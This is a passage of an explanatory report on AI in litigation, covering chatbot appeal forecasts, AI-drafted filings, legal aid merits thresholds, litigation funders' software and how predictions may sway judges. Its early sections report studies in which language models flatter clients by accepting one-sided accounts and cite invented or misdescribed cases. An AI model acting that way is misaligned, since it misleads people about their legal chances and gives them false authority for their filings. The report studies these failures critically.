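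A chatbot's confidence is also a poor guide to whether its forecast is right. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, the test on prediction-market questions described earlier, the models remained too confident even on questions they got wrong. There is no obvious reason to expect a chatbot's confidence to be more reliable when an appellant describes only one side of a dispute.

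Simulated legal consultations show the effect of a one-sided account more clearly. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses consultations based on 461 Chinese and American court cases. For each case, legal experts wrote one version of the facts as the client believed them and another based on what the court found. The client's version was disputed in about two-thirds of the paired facts. A model playing the lawyer knew neither version at the start. It could exchange up to ten messages with a simulated client, who answered from the client's version, and then had to write a legal analysis.

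A panel of other language models scored the results against checklists written by the experts. GPT-5.5, the best of 26 models, collected 84% of the relevant facts but asked only 58% of the follow-up questions the experts considered necessary. It scored 0.562 out of 1 for legal reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.440, and a small model specialised in law came last with 0.076. Models released since then may do better.

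Zhang and colleagues found that models often accepted a client's unproven story and turned it into legal analysis in the client's favour, which they call legal sycophancy. The models also did worse with clients who deferred to them or were reluctant to say much. An appellant who knows little law and feels intimidated could easily do either. The test did not ask for probabilities, but a model that accepts a false account of the trial will probably overestimate the chance of winning an appeal.

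Chatbots are sycophantic partly because developers train them using people's ratings of their answers. According to *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026), this has unintentionally rewarded models for agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy. An appellant can check for this effect by describing the same ruling in a new conversation from the winner's point of view. If one account produces a 60% chance of reversal and the other produces 10%, the estimate depends more on whose account the chatbot was given than on the ruling. Pasting in the ruling should also help, because it contains the judge's reasons for rejecting the user's account.

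### Invented cases

Chatbots sometimes cite court decisions that do not exist. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, reports that courts worldwide have issued more than 2,000 decisions involving material fabricated by AI, according to a database kept by researcher Damien Charlotin. Most involve unrepresented people, but more than 800 involve lawyers. The total covers all kinds of courts, and it cannot be converted into a rate because nobody knows how many filings people wrote with AI.

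An invented precedent that appears to settle a point in someone's favour can make their weak case look likely to succeed and lead them to appeal. It then appears in the brief, where it can damage the appeal if the other side or the judge discovers that it is false.

It is easy to check whether a cited case exists. Free Law Project, the non-profit that published Hicks's article, offers a free service that looks up a citation and takes the user to the case if it exists. It also lets people connect some chatbots to its collection of real decisions. Neither tool can confirm that a case supports the argument, and *Sycophants in the Courtroom* describes chatbots citing real cases for rulings they don't contain. Someone still has to read the decision, which is hard for a person without legal training.

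AI-written briefs can contain mistakes other than false citations. Hicks cites tests in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, relied on decisions that courts had since set aside, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. Dropping an argument is especially dangerous on appeal, because the court may treat the argument as waived. A forecast made before the brief was written will then overstate the appellant's chances, because it was based on an argument the appellant is no longer making.

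### The rise in cases without lawyers

The best figures on what unrepresented people have done since chatbots appeared come from American trial courts. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) studied more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. The share with an unrepresented party stayed around 11% from 2005 to 2022, then rose to 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025. These cases increased from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490, while the number of cases with lawyers hardly changed. Almost all the growth came from people bringing lawsuits without a lawyer, and the number of cases in which only the defendant lacked one fell slightly.

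These cases also produce more paperwork. By the second quarter of 2025, the number of docket entries (recorded filings, orders and other events) per court in the first 180 days of unrepresented cases was 158% above its earlier average. Entries per case rose by 38%, from 16.9 to 23.3, which implies that the number of such cases per court also rose, by about 87%. Entries per case rose by 23% in cases with lawyers.

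Case outcomes changed much less than case volume. Among unrepresented litigants' cases that ended within 180 days, judges dismissed about 60% before chatbots arrived and 63% afterwards. Settlements rose from about 20% to 23%, clear defeats fell from 19% to 13%, and clear wins stayed below 1%. If easier drafting had mainly attracted hopeless claims, outcomes should have become noticeably worse.

*The New Pro Se*, by Cohen-Sasson, examined complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit. It measured how much sentence length varied, how varied the vocabulary was, and how often the text used words typical of AI writing, then flagged complaints with high combined scores. Some complaints written before ChatGPT were also flagged, so the increase in the flagged share is more useful than the share itself. Among complaints not written on a court's standard form, that share rose by 13.9 percentage points.

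Flagged complaints contained more legal citations but fared worse. The table compares completed civil rights and other statutory cases whose complaints were not written on standard forms.

| Result | Flagged as AI-like | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissed | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Plaintiff won, among cases with a clear judgment | 6.4% | 8.4% |

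The difference in win rates could easily be due to chance, because only 47 flagged cases ended in a clear judgment. The difference in dismissals is more reliable, but many recent cases were still open and may end differently. That difference is also compatible with Shah and Levy's stable results. If about one complaint in six is flagged, and flagged complaints are 7.5 percentage points more likely to be dismissed, the overall dismissal rate rises by only a little over one point.

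Cohen-Sasson offers several explanations for the higher dismissal rate. A chatbot may add citations and formal language without supplying the specific facts that federal judges look for in a complaint. Easier drafting may lead people to file claims they would once have abandoned, and an agreeable chatbot may convince them that a weak claim is strong. Cohen-Sasson could not test these explanations against each other. People with weaker cases may also be more likely to turn to AI because no lawyer will represent them.

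The new filers do not seem to be mainly the poorest litigants. The share of unrepresented plaintiffs with a fee waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9% after ChatGPT's release, and flagged complaints were not significantly more likely than unflagged ones to come from plaintiffs with a waiver. Flagged complaints were more likely to come from people who had not appeared earlier in the sample (79.4%, against 70.2% of unflagged complaints), which suggests that serial litigants are not the main users.

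### Did AI cause the rise?

Neither study shows that AI caused the increase. Shah and Levy say they do not claim to identify a causal effect, although they call the rise "technology-driven" in their conclusion. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that they neglected other causes. Filings had been rising since 2021, before ChatGPT, and household debt and missed payments were growing. In 2025 the federal government also cut back its enforcement of consumer protection and civil rights law, which may have left more people to sue for themselves.

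In Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts similarly accepts that people use AI to write court papers, but says nobody has established whether it is "driving litigation that otherwise would not have come to court". The two responses are worded so similarly that they should probably count as one objection.

The economic explanation fits some of the evidence poorly. Georgetown Law points out that people who fall behind on their debts get sued, but that would produce more unrepresented defendants, and the growth was among plaintiffs. Hardship could still lead more people to sue over foreclosures or lost jobs. Shah and Levy say the unrepresented share was stable for two decades, but Georgetown Law sees a rise in their data from 10% to 14% between 2008 and 2012, around the last recession. If Georgetown Law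 is right, much of the recent increase would be less unusual than it looks. Weaker federal enforcement might explain some of the jump in 2025, but not the rise the year before.

Georgetown Law also distrusts software that detects AI writing, partly because it has wrongly flagged people who are not native English speakers. Shah and Levy used a commercial detector on 1,600 complaints. It flagged only one of the 800 filed from 2019 to 2022, but 18% of those from early 2026. Lawyers' complaints were overrepresented in the sample, so the detector might wrongly flag other people's writing more often. Cohen-Sasson's method handles this problem better because it compares unrepresented people's complaints before and after ChatGPT. If the writing style of non-native speakers triggered the flag, it should have done so in both periods. Together, the studies make it very likely that many more people are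 using AI to write complaints, but it remains unknown how many of them would have sued anyway.

### Whether appeals have risen too

Unrepresented federal appeals have not surged comparably so far. McAlister cites official figures of 21,423 unrepresented appeals and similar proceedings in the year to September 2021, or 48% of the total. In the year to September 2025, there were 20,878, or 50% (see the first section). That is about 2.5% fewer than four years earlier, despite a 9.3% rise in the most recent year.

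That recent growth could be the start of a rise, since people can normally appeal only after a trial court has finished with their case. But the appeal figures include prisoners, who bring many of the unrepresented appeals and probably have little access to chatbots, so figures that exclude them would be a better guide.

Shah and Levy grouped types of case by how often people had handled them without a lawyer before 2022. The unrepresented share rose sharply in the types where this was already common, such as civil rights and foreclosure, and barely changed in the others. Reviews of earlier decisions, including social security reviews and bankruptcy appeals, made up 30% of the group with little change and 6% of the group with the sharp rise. Cohen-Sasson found that the unrepresented share of social security cases fell by 2.3 percentage points.

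In a review, as in an appeal, a person has to find a legal error in an existing record. Chatbots may so far have been more useful for turning someone's experience into a complaint than for finding such errors. The evidence is only suggestive, because the slow-moving group also includes patent and insurance cases, which are difficult for other reasons.

### Drafting help and forecasts

Drafting help makes filing easier, so it should bring in more cases, including weaker ones. Accurate forecasts help people decide whether to file, so they should raise the share of cases that succeed. In the trial courts, filings have risen steeply and wins remain rare, which looks much more like the effect of drafting help than of good forecasts.

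Chatbots may still be influencing people's expectations. Shah and Levy note that people can learn from a chatbot about a legal claim they did not know they had. Like a forecast, this information changes their view of whether a case is worth bringing, but it is useful only if the claim is sound.

Cohen-Sasson told Law360 Pulse that AI has removed two obstacles to weak lawsuits, the effort of writing a complaint and the lawyer who warned that the case was poor. But lawyers also turn down cases for reasons other than merit. Nan Zhong, a software engineering manager, approached about 80 lawyers and legal organisations about suing universities that had rejected Zhong's son. Some declined because the universities had far greater resources. Zhong used AI to write the lawsuits and has since partly defeated an attempt to dismiss one of them, which suggests that the case was not hopeless, though it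 may still fail.

Poor drafting can also ruin a reasonable case. A defence lawyer told Law360 Pulse about an opponent who filed five or six very long amended complaints, apparently with AI's help. The court struck out most of them and then dismissed the lawsuit, although the lawyer thought the opponent would have recovered something with proper representation. An accurate forecast of the claim's merits would not have prevented this.

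A calibrated forecast could replace some of the warning a lawyer would give, but only if people see it early enough. In Mexico City, forecasts had their clearest effect on settlement when neutral staff explained them to workers in person. A chatbot that has just helped someone write thirty pages of argument is poorly placed to assess them independently, and the user may be reluctant to waste the effort. A tool for appeals could instead start with the judge's ruling and ask the user about possible errors. It could then estimate the chance of success on each error, warn separately about procedural risks, and offer to draft the papers only after the user had seen the results.

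## How forecasts affect who gets a lawyer

People who cannot pay a lawyer by the hour usually need someone else to take on the cost. This may be a lawyer who works for a share of the winnings, a legal aid body, their legal expenses insurer, or a litigation funder, a company that pays for a lawsuit in return for part of the award. All of them estimate the chance of winning before they agree. Forecasting software can supply that estimate as a viability score, sometimes combined with the likely award and cost.

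When deciding whether to fund a case, a legal aid body compares the appeal's predicted chance of success with a cut-off set by law. A legal expenses insurer compares it with the cut-off in its policy, commonly a better than even chance. Lawyers and funders use the prediction to compare what they expect to earn with what they expect to spend.

### When a good appeal is a bad investment for the lawyer

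Suppose that an appeal is worth 10,000 if it succeeds. The lawyer takes 30% of anything won, gets nothing after a loss, and would have to put in work worth 1,200. If s is the lawyer's share, B the sum at stake and K the cost of the work, the lawyer gains on average when

p > K / (sB)

Here the lawyer breaks even at a 40% chance of winning (1,200 / 3,000). The client keeps 7,000 after a win and, if a loss means owing the other side 1,000, gains on average at any chance above 12.5% (1,000 / 8,000). An appeal with a 25% chance is therefore well worth bringing for the client, but a lawyer on these terms would lose money on average, and a more accurate forecast would not narrow the gap between the two thresholds.

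Whether forecasts help more people get a lawyer depends on which cases lawyers would take without forecasts. In the earlier example of 1,000 possible appeals, 210 would succeed. A lawyer who could not tell strong appeals from weak ones would expect an average fee of 630 for work costing 1,200, and so would turn everyone away. With the tool, the lawyer could take the 215 people with a favourable forecast, who have about a 50% chance of winning and would bring in an average fee of nearly 1,500.

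Suppose instead that the work costs only 600. Without the tool, the lawyer would take all 1,000 appeals at a small profit. With it, the lawyer would take the same 215 as before and turn down the other 785, including 103 people who would have won. Fewer people would therefore have a lawyer because of the tool, whereas in the first market 215 more people would have one. Real lawyers fall somewhere between these two cases because they already use their experience to screen clients.

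Supporters of these tools hope that lawyers will use the time they save to help clients they now refuse, and use income from safe cases to fund risky ones. In the second market, dropping the 785 people raises the lawyer's total profit from 30,000 to 192,000. The lawyer could then cover the average total loss of 162,000 from taking them back, but would be giving that money away.

A lawyer with a steady income from safe cases can afford to take some appeals that will probably fail but would win a lot of money. If the lawyer's fee is 30% of the award, an appeal with a 10% chance of winning 100,000 brings in 3,000 on average for work costing 1,200, but nine times out of ten the lawyer earns nothing. Forecasts might also show that a neglected type of claim wins more often than lawyers assume. Neither effect does much for someone whose appeal is both unlikely to succeed and worth little money.

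### A percentage that already decides who gets help

Legal aid decisions in England and Wales have used estimates of an applicant's chance of success for years. Under *The Civil Legal Aid (Merits Criteria) Regulations 2013* (2013), the Director of Legal Aid Casework, or someone the Director authorises, estimates the chance that an applicant will obtain the outcome a reasonable person would aim for. The regulations do not prescribe a method for estimating this percentage. *Table of Delegated Functions Merits Criteria 15 July 2026* (2026), an official list of who may take which decisions, still includes this assessment.

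The table shows the ordinary rules for full representation, the form of legal aid that pays a lawyer to run a case in court. The case must also be of a type that legal aid covers, and the applicant must usually have a low enough income.

| Band | Chance of success | Does the case pass the prospects test? | Damages needed in an ordinary money claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very good | 80% or more | Yes | More than the likely costs |
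| Good | 60% to under 80% | Yes | More than twice the likely costs |
| Moderate | 50% to under 60% | Yes | More than four times the likely costs |
| Marginal | 45% to under 50% | Only with special importance | Not applicable |
| Borderline | Disputed law, facts or expert evidence prevent an estimate | Only with special importance | Not applicable |
| Poor | Under 45% | No | Not applicable |
| Unclear | Further investigation should allow an estimate | No, but legal aid may fund the investigation | Not applicable |

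A case has "special importance" if it offers real benefits to the wider public, or if it concerns the life, liberty or physical safety of the applicant or their family, or an immediate risk of homelessness. Some fields have more generous rules. In judicial review and immigration cases, a marginal or borderline case can also pass if it alleges a breach of human rights. A tenant defending a possession claim can pass with marginal or borderline prospects and no special importance, and mental health tribunal cases have no percentage test.

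If a tenant's true chance of success is 52% and the assessor's estimate is ten points too low, the case is rated poor instead of moderate, skipping the marginal band, which is only five points wide. The application then fails even if the tenant risks homelessness, because the exceptions do not cover poor cases. The same error would move every case with a true chance between 50% and 55% into the poor band.

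An estimate that is too high can let a claim pass the damages test when it should fail. A claim for £30,000 that has the same 52% chance and would cost £10,000 to run fails, because a moderate case requires damages of more than £40,000. If the assessor puts the chance at 62%, the claim passes, because the damages need only exceed £20,000. Raising an estimate by a single percentage point, from 59% to 60%, also halves the damages required.

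That precision would be hard to achieve with software. Even the Supreme Court model described earlier was off by about six percentage points on average, more than the width of the marginal band. The cut-off is also in the middle of the range, among the hard cases where forecasts help least.

Two of the bands are also not numerical. An assessor who finds that the law is seriously disputed can call a case borderline, which keeps it eligible if it is important enough. A program that always returns a percentage might give the same case 40%, and anyone who copied that figure into the form would reclassify the case as poor. To fit this test, a tool would have to report when it cannot make a useful estimate.

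### The cut-off and appeals

When someone seeks legal aid for an appeal, the assessor considers their chance of winning it. This test is hard to meet because most appeals fail. The 215 Brazilian appellants with favourable forecasts would succeed 49.8% of the time, just inside the marginal band. An English judge may give permission to appeal because the appeal has a real prospect of success, but that prospect can be well below 50%, so the appellant may still be refused legal aid.

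A parent who opposes a care order at first instance can have a lawyer without passing a prospects test, but the regulations do not extend this exemption to appeals from final orders. The assessor of a first-instance case must ignore the prospects of any later appeal. That rule hurts people whose claims are likely to lose under existing precedent and can succeed only if a higher court reconsiders that precedent.

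The cut-off has moved as courts and ministers disagreed about it. According to Legal Action Group's *Significant changes to merits tests from Monday*, a judge's criticism led the government in 2015 to let some cases with a 20% to 50% chance of success qualify. A year later it raised the floor to 45%. Legal Action Group's *Change to legal aid merits test* reports that the minister, Oliver Heald, defended funding below 50% by saying there had always been exceptions. A person with a 30% chance could therefore qualify in some circumstances in early 2016 but not by that autumn. Better forecasting could not have settled which rule was right, because the dispute was about how much public money to risk on people who would probably lose.

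### A claim that past cases counted against

People with unusual claims are most at risk from a score based on past results. The Supreme Court of California's *Elisa B. v. Superior Court* (2005) concerned two women, Elisa and Emily, who had planned a family together. Emily gave birth to twins after insemination with an anonymous donor's sperm, and Elisa supported the household. After they separated, Elisa stopped providing financial support. In June 2001 El Dorado County asked a court to declare Elisa the twins' parent and order her to pay child support.

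A tool that looked for similar cases that month would have found California appeal court decisions from 1990, 1991 and 1997 holding that women in Elisa's position were not legal parents. Those cases involved women who wanted custody or contact, but the reasoning seemed to defeat a claim for support as well. A private lawyer who saw only those decisions might reasonably have declined to act for Emily.

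The law shifted while the case was under way. In 2002 the state's Supreme Court ruled that a man with no biological link to a child could be the presumed father if he had taken the child into his home and treated it as his own. The trial judge ordered Elisa to pay $1,815 a month. The Court of Appeal relied on an earlier statement that California law recognises only one natural mother, and told the judge to dismiss the case. In 2005 the Supreme Court reversed that decision and applied the rule about presumed fathers to women. Justice Joyce Kennard wrote separately that the 2002 ruling had made this result "a foregone conclusion".

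That remark makes the case a less straightforward warning about software. By the time the county had to decide whether to go to the Supreme Court, a lawyer who reasoned by analogy from fathers to mothers could have rated the county's chances highly. A tool that searched for disputes between same-sex couples would still have found three defeats. A current language model might well identify the analogy if given the 2002 ruling, but no tool could have used that ruling in June 2001, because it did not yet exist. A score at intake can reflect only the law as it stands that day, and a client who is turned away may never return for a new score.

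The case also reached court without depending on a private lawyer's view of its prospects. State law made the county responsible for establishing child support, and the county was paying for the family's public assistance. An unusual claim with a low forecast score is more likely to be brought when someone has a reason other than a fee to bring it. Campaigning organisations and government lawyers can bring such claims, but they cannot take every client who has one.

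### Lawyers turned away discrimination claims before the software came

Lawyers steered clients towards easier claims long before they could buy a viability score. In *Post-Racial Hydraulics*, Alexander, Eigen and Rich (2016) interviewed fifteen senior American employment lawyers, mostly about first-instance work. They routinely declined clients with race discrimination claims and took others with claims for unpaid wages. Sometimes they accepted a client who described discrimination, but looked for a wage claim in what the client told them.

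One lawyer called discrimination cases "basically unwinnable in most federal circuits", but the lawyers also had other reasons to prefer wage claims. Payroll records can prove unpaid overtime, while a worker who alleges discrimination usually has to prove what the employer intended. Wage law also guaranteed lawyers' fees to the winner. Bringing both claims together was awkward because the worker had to go through an official complaints process before suing for discrimination, and the time limit for the wage claim kept running in the meantime.

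A wage claim can be a poor substitute for a discrimination claim. Alexander and colleagues discuss a case in which mostly Black workers who caught chickens for the poultry company Perdue established their right to overtime pay. A successful discrimination claim might have challenged how the company and its crew leaders assigned jobs and given the workers a way into better ones. There is no evidence that their lawyers considered and rejected such a claim.

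The interviews show how this kind of screening works, but not how common it is. The researchers chose lawyers who knew both fields, found some through others' recommendations, and said their method could not measure the size of any effect. Federal discrimination filings had been falling since the late 1990s while wage filings rose. This fits the researchers' account, but the trends could have other causes.

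A viability score could make lawyers more or less willing to take discrimination claims. If it only reflected the low average success rate of these claims, it would reinforce the doubts lawyers already have. A score that separated strong claims from weak ones could show a lawyer that a particular client was worth taking. Even then, the lawyer might prefer a wage claim with the same chance of success, because it costs less to prove and the fee is more certain.

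### What funders actually use

Litigation funders have the clearest financial reason to forecast results, and several have described their methods. The table draws on interviews in Bloomberg Government's *AI Helps Litigation Funders Mine Court Dockets for Legal Gold* (2024) and on information from Burford Capital, the largest funder, about its own pricing model.

| Funder | What the software does | Who judges the case |
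|---|---|---|
| Legalist | Searches court records by court, judge and case type, then contacts likely clients | Staff assess its merit and value |
| Qanlex | Screens, ranks and contacts cases in Latin America and Europe | Staff investigate before investing |
| Apex | Helps rule out cases | An internal assessment team |
| Burford | Helps evaluate and price cases, using its own past cases | In-house lawyers and analysts |
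| Parabellum | Tracks cases it has already funded | Staff, who find cases through contacts |

These are the companies' own accounts, but they suggest that funders use software mostly to find cases to review, and that people then decide which ones to fund. The search still affects claimants, because a funder may never review a case that the software misses. Qanlex sometimes had to switch its system off because it found more leads than the staff could handle.

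Apex's website promoted AI that could predict outcomes, timelines and settlement amounts, but its chief executive, Maurice Power, told Bloomberg Government that the available data was quite poor and the ability to predict limited. His statement deserves more weight than the website because it undercuts his own company's marketing. Apex had started out with CourtQuant, a forecasting company that later shut down, and then hired people to build a similar model.

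Burford Capital's *Christopher Bogart contributes chapter on generative AI and arbitration finance* (2026) reports its chief executive's view that generative AI cannot yet predict outcomes or replace human judgment about investments. Burford has an interest in that conclusion, because it presents its private data and experienced staff as the better alternative.

In Bloomberg Government's *AI Is Disrupting Mass Torts With the Promise of Lower Costs*, the co-founder of the software seller Theo AI says that its tool is 95.6% accurate and that funders use it to assess claims brought by large groups of injured people. The accuracy figure means little without details of the test. Stanford Law School's *Predict.Law* (2026) records a demonstration of a product that values a new client's case from documents gathered at intake. The demonstration shows that a law firm can buy such a score, but not that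 any firm has refused a client because of one. There is even less public evidence that legal aid bodies use forecasting software at intake.

Most of this activity also has little to do with people bringing small appeals. Qanlex invests at least $100,000 in a case and prefers breach of contract claims, and Apex funds commercial disputes. A funder's forecast is more likely to determine whether a company can sue than whether a parent can challenge a custody ruling.

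### How the other side's forecast can cost someone a lawyer

An insurer or large employer can influence whether its opponent finds a lawyer by changing what the case is worth. In *Legal Tech and the Litigation Playing Field*, Engstrom and Engstrom (2023) argue that forecasting tools will favour such repeat players because they have more technical skill and, above all, confidential records of past settlements.

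American car insurers have used a program called Colossus since the 1990s to value injury claims. An insurance adjuster enters details of the injury, the treatment, who was at fault and who the claimant's lawyer is. The program converts these into a points total, then uses settings specific to each insurer to convert the total into a settlement range. Some insurers require a supervisor's approval for any offer outside the range.

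The consulting firm McKinsey found that payments on claims assessed with the program Colossus fell by around 20% at the insurer Allstate. Part of the drop may reflect fewer exaggerated claims, although critics allege that some insurers set the program to produce low offers. Either way, lower offers can make a case unprofitable for a lawyer who is paid a share of the settlement. If a claim would once have settled for $15,000, a lawyer on a one-third share would have received $5,000. A 20% cut reduces that fee to $4,000. If the work costs $4,500, the lawyer will now refuse the client, even when the other driver was plainly at fault.

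Taking the insurer to trial is seldom a solution. The median jury award in an American car accident case was $17,000 in 2005, which would have earned the lawyer only about $5,500. Engstrom and Engstrom quote McKinsey's advice to Allstate to "win by exploiting the economics of the practice of law".

They also describe software that Walmart developed with a law firm and a technology company for employment disputes and claims by customers who fall in its shops. It reportedly drafts court papers and predicts the result and cost of fighting a claim, partly from who the claimant's lawyer is. Walmart could then settle with people who have strong claims and good lawyers, and fight those who have weak claims or less capable lawyers. A claimant might face a harder fight just because their lawyer has a poor record. But that record partly reflects which clients the lawyer accepted, so a lawyer who takes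 risky cases could look less skilled than one who takes only safe ones.

### Do free tools and open data level the field?

Engstrom and Engstrom doubt that publishing more data would remove the repeat players' advantage. About half of the injury claims in which the claimant has a lawyer end before anyone files a lawsuit, and many of the rest appear in court records only as dismissals that do not mention the sum paid. They wrote before cheap general language models became widely available, and part of their argument has since weakened.

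The gap in skill between individuals and repeat players has narrowed most. A single researcher built the Supreme Court model from an open language model, and Free Law Project's citation checker is free. But repeat players such as insurers can use the same models and add their own private records, which cheap software does not give individuals. Apex had money and a commercial reason to succeed, so its difficulties support the view that data is the main obstacle.

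The advantage of having private data should be smaller for appeals, because appeal rulings are normally public and predicting a reversal does not require knowing what similar claims settled for. Some advantage remains because some appeals settle and commercial databases have the gaps described earlier. An agency such as Brazil's social security institute also knows which of its files contain mistakes that no published ruling mentions.

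Private data does not guarantee good forecasts. Bloomberg Government's *The Real Test for Burford Capital Starts Now* (2026) reports that an American appeal court reversed an order for Argentina to pay $16 billion in a case that Burford had backed. One defeat is weak evidence of a funder's skill, because a funder who correctly chose cases with a 70% chance of winning would still lose about three in ten. But it does show that even a funder with an unusually large private archive cannot be sure how a single appeal will end.

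The Mexico City experiments challenge the pessimistic view more strongly, because free forecasts led workers to hire better lawyers. Those forecasts included expected settlements, which American insurers do not share. The researchers could calculate them because the court recorded the outcomes of settled cases, which many American courts do not do.

Cheap AI may do more to help people find lawyers by reducing the cost of legal work than by improving forecasts. Law, disrupted (2024), a podcast on which Burford's chief executive appeared, discussed how automated document review had let smaller firms take on large competition cases they could not handle before. In the first example in this section, halving the cost of the work from 1,200 to 600 would lower the lawyer's threshold from 40% to 20%. A client with a 25% chance would then be worth representing, even though the forecast had not changed.

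## How judges may change when their decisions are predicted

Forecasts could influence judges in at least six ways. A court may show its judges forecasts of the cases before them, or a trial judge may look up the chance of reversal before signing a ruling. Companies may publish a judge's record, and court managers may use similar data to spot unusual rulings. Parties may use forecasts to pick a judge, and courts may tighten their rules if cheap software brings in more cases.

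Most of the evidence comes from related practices, such as risk scores for criminal defendants and public lists of late rulings. None of the studies below compares judges' rulings before and after litigants gained access to prediction tools, and most concern first-instance judges.

### When the judge sees the forecast

People who see a number before they make an estimate tend to guess closer to that number, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Suppose an appeal judge reads the papers and thinks there is a 60% chance that the first ruling was wrong. The court's software then gives the appeal a 13% chance of succeeding. If the judge gives the forecast 30% of the weight, the new estimate is 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 13, or about 46%, and the judge leans towards affirming.

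Giving weight to a forecast would improve a judge's decision only if the forecast contains something the judge missed. The Brazilian models ignore the appellant's arguments, so using their forecasts gives the first ruling extra weight at the expense of those arguments. But the models also detected clues in first rulings that experienced readers missed, so their forecasts might still help.

De Menezes-Neto and Clementino suggest that courts could use such software to evaluate each appeal and propose the best outcome. They expect it to help courts treat similar cases consistently and get through more cases. Judges could be strongly tempted to accept the proposal in a system where each small claims judge tries more than 9,000 cases a year.

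The best field evidence comes from American criminal courts, where tools such as the Public Safety Assessment estimate whether a defendant will miss a hearing or commit another offence. The judge sees the score and still makes the decision. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed this research in *Man and Machine* and concluded that the scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. In one laboratory experiment, participants who saw the algorithm's advice changed their predictions in only 7% of cases.

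The review also covers the first randomised trial of such scores in a working court, with 1,891 cases. Judges who received the assessment followed its recommendation 70% of the time, but their error rates in predicting new offences did not differ significantly from those in cases without it. The 70% figure overstates the tool's influence, because judges would often have made the same decision anyway. The trial may also have been too small to detect a difference in errors. The main outcomes occurred in about 30% of cases, so if half the cases included a score, the trial would probably miss a difference smaller than about six percentage points.

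Judges in several American studies often overrode the scores. In Virginia, sentencing recommendations influenced judges less over time, whereas growing dependence would have increased their influence. But some scores do change decisions. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes a study in which AI recommendations reduced jail time for this group, although racial bias persisted.

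A trial of a prediction tool can also underestimate how much judges would rely on forecasts if every case came with one. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models a judge who becomes more responsive to recommendations as a larger share of cases carry one. Such a judge would rely on recommendations less in a trial that provides them in only half the cases than after a full rollout.

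A more basic problem with applying this evidence to appeals is that a risk score predicts an event outside the courtroom, while a forecast of an appeal predicts what the judges themselves will do. If a judge releases someone with a low risk score and that person commits a crime, the mistake becomes visible. But when judges follow a wrong forecast of an appeal, their ruling matches it and the tool appears to have been right, so they get no warning that they are relying on it too much.

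A model trained to predict judges' decisions can make better decisions than the judges themselves. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe work by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, who trained one model to predict judges' bail decisions instead of defendants' later conduct. In a simulation, following the predicted decisions reduced crime more than the judges' actual decisions had. This is probably because a model trained on thousands of decisions averages out the effects of fatigue, mood and irrelevant details on individual decisions. The result is probably the strongest argument that following forecasts could reduce errors as well as make rulings more alike.

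The same review describes a study by Angelova and colleagues of 62 judges, some of whom outperformed the algorithm's recommendations. These judges seemed better at picking out useful facts the algorithm lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. The less successful judges gave too much weight to facts that predicted little, such as an address in another state. A forecast would therefore improve the decisions of the less successful judges but worsen those of judges who already outperform the algorithm.

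Researchers could test whether forecasts inform judges or only anchor their decisions by using simulated appeals in which experts had already agreed whether the first ruling contained an error. Judges would record a provisional decision, see either an accurate or a misleading forecast, and then make a final decision. If they moved towards misleading forecasts as readily as towards accurate ones, that would indicate anchoring.

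A court could keep the public's trust even if its judges did little more than approve forecasts, so public confidence would not show whether they were using their own judgment. In two experiments with 7,651 participants, reported in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) found that the gap in perceived fairness between AI and human judges disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation, even minimally.

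AI tools that make no predictions can also change a court's work. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly divided 1,559 Pakistani trial judges into groups with and without JudgeGPT, a chatbot that searches Pakistani law and helps with drafting. Where judges were also trained to use the tool, a district with the median level of exposure resolved 6.3% more cases a year, and the rate of appeals fell slightly. Appeals may have fallen because judges made fewer mistakes, but losing parties may also have been less inclined to challenge a well-written ruling, much as explanations reduced people's intention to appeal in the British experiment.

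### Writing to avoid reversal

A trial judge could run a draft ruling through the same software before signing it. De Menezes-Neto and Clementino point out that judges may also want to know whether a higher court would overrule them. If the software predicted that a reversal was likely, the judge might check the reasoning again, or change the result simply to avoid being overruled.

Judges respond to actual reversals. Bhuller and Sigstad (2025), in *Feedback and Learning*, studied criminal cases in Norway, where courts randomly assign cases to both trial judges and appeal panels. Some panels reverse more often than others, so whether a trial judge is reversed depends partly on which panel happens to hear the appeal. This let the researchers measure the effect of a reversal even if weaker judges are reversed more often.

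After an appeal court reversed their decisions, judges changed how often they imposed prison sentences, in the direction the court had taken. The change was larger when judges' earlier views were less firm and when the reversal carried more information, as expected if they were learning from reversals. But they changed more than Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs with new evidence, would justify.

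A well-calibrated forecast might moderate this overreaction, because it summarises thousands of rulings, whereas a reversal comes from a single panel. It could also worsen it by reminding judges of the risk of reversal in every case, including the many that nobody will appeal.

The Norwegian judges reacted to actual reversals, and a predicted reversal may affect judges less. It is also uncertain how much judges fear reversal. *Fear of Reversal as an Explanation of Lower Court Compliance* summarises evidence that American lower courts mostly follow higher courts' precedents, but adds that it is "far from obvious" why. Judges may agree with the precedents or believe they have a duty to follow them. Such judges would need a forecast only when the law was unclear, and forecasts tend to be least reliable in those cases.

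An imprecise tool would not protect even a judge who cared only about reversals. In the earlier example of 1,000 rulings, the tool predicts that 215 will be reversed and is right about 107 of them. Suppose the judge changes the result in all 215, the appeal court would accept only one result in each case, and the losing party always appeals. The judge would then avoid 107 reversals but cause 108 others.

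| | Reversals if the judge keeps every draft | Reversals if the judge changes all 215 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool forecasts reversal (215 rulings) | 107 | 108 |
| Tool forecasts no reversal (785 rulings) | 103 | 103 |
| Total | 210 | 211 |

The judge would fix 107 rulings and spoil 108 good ones. The tool would be more useful as a reason to review those 215 drafts, since about half of them contain something the appeal court would reject.

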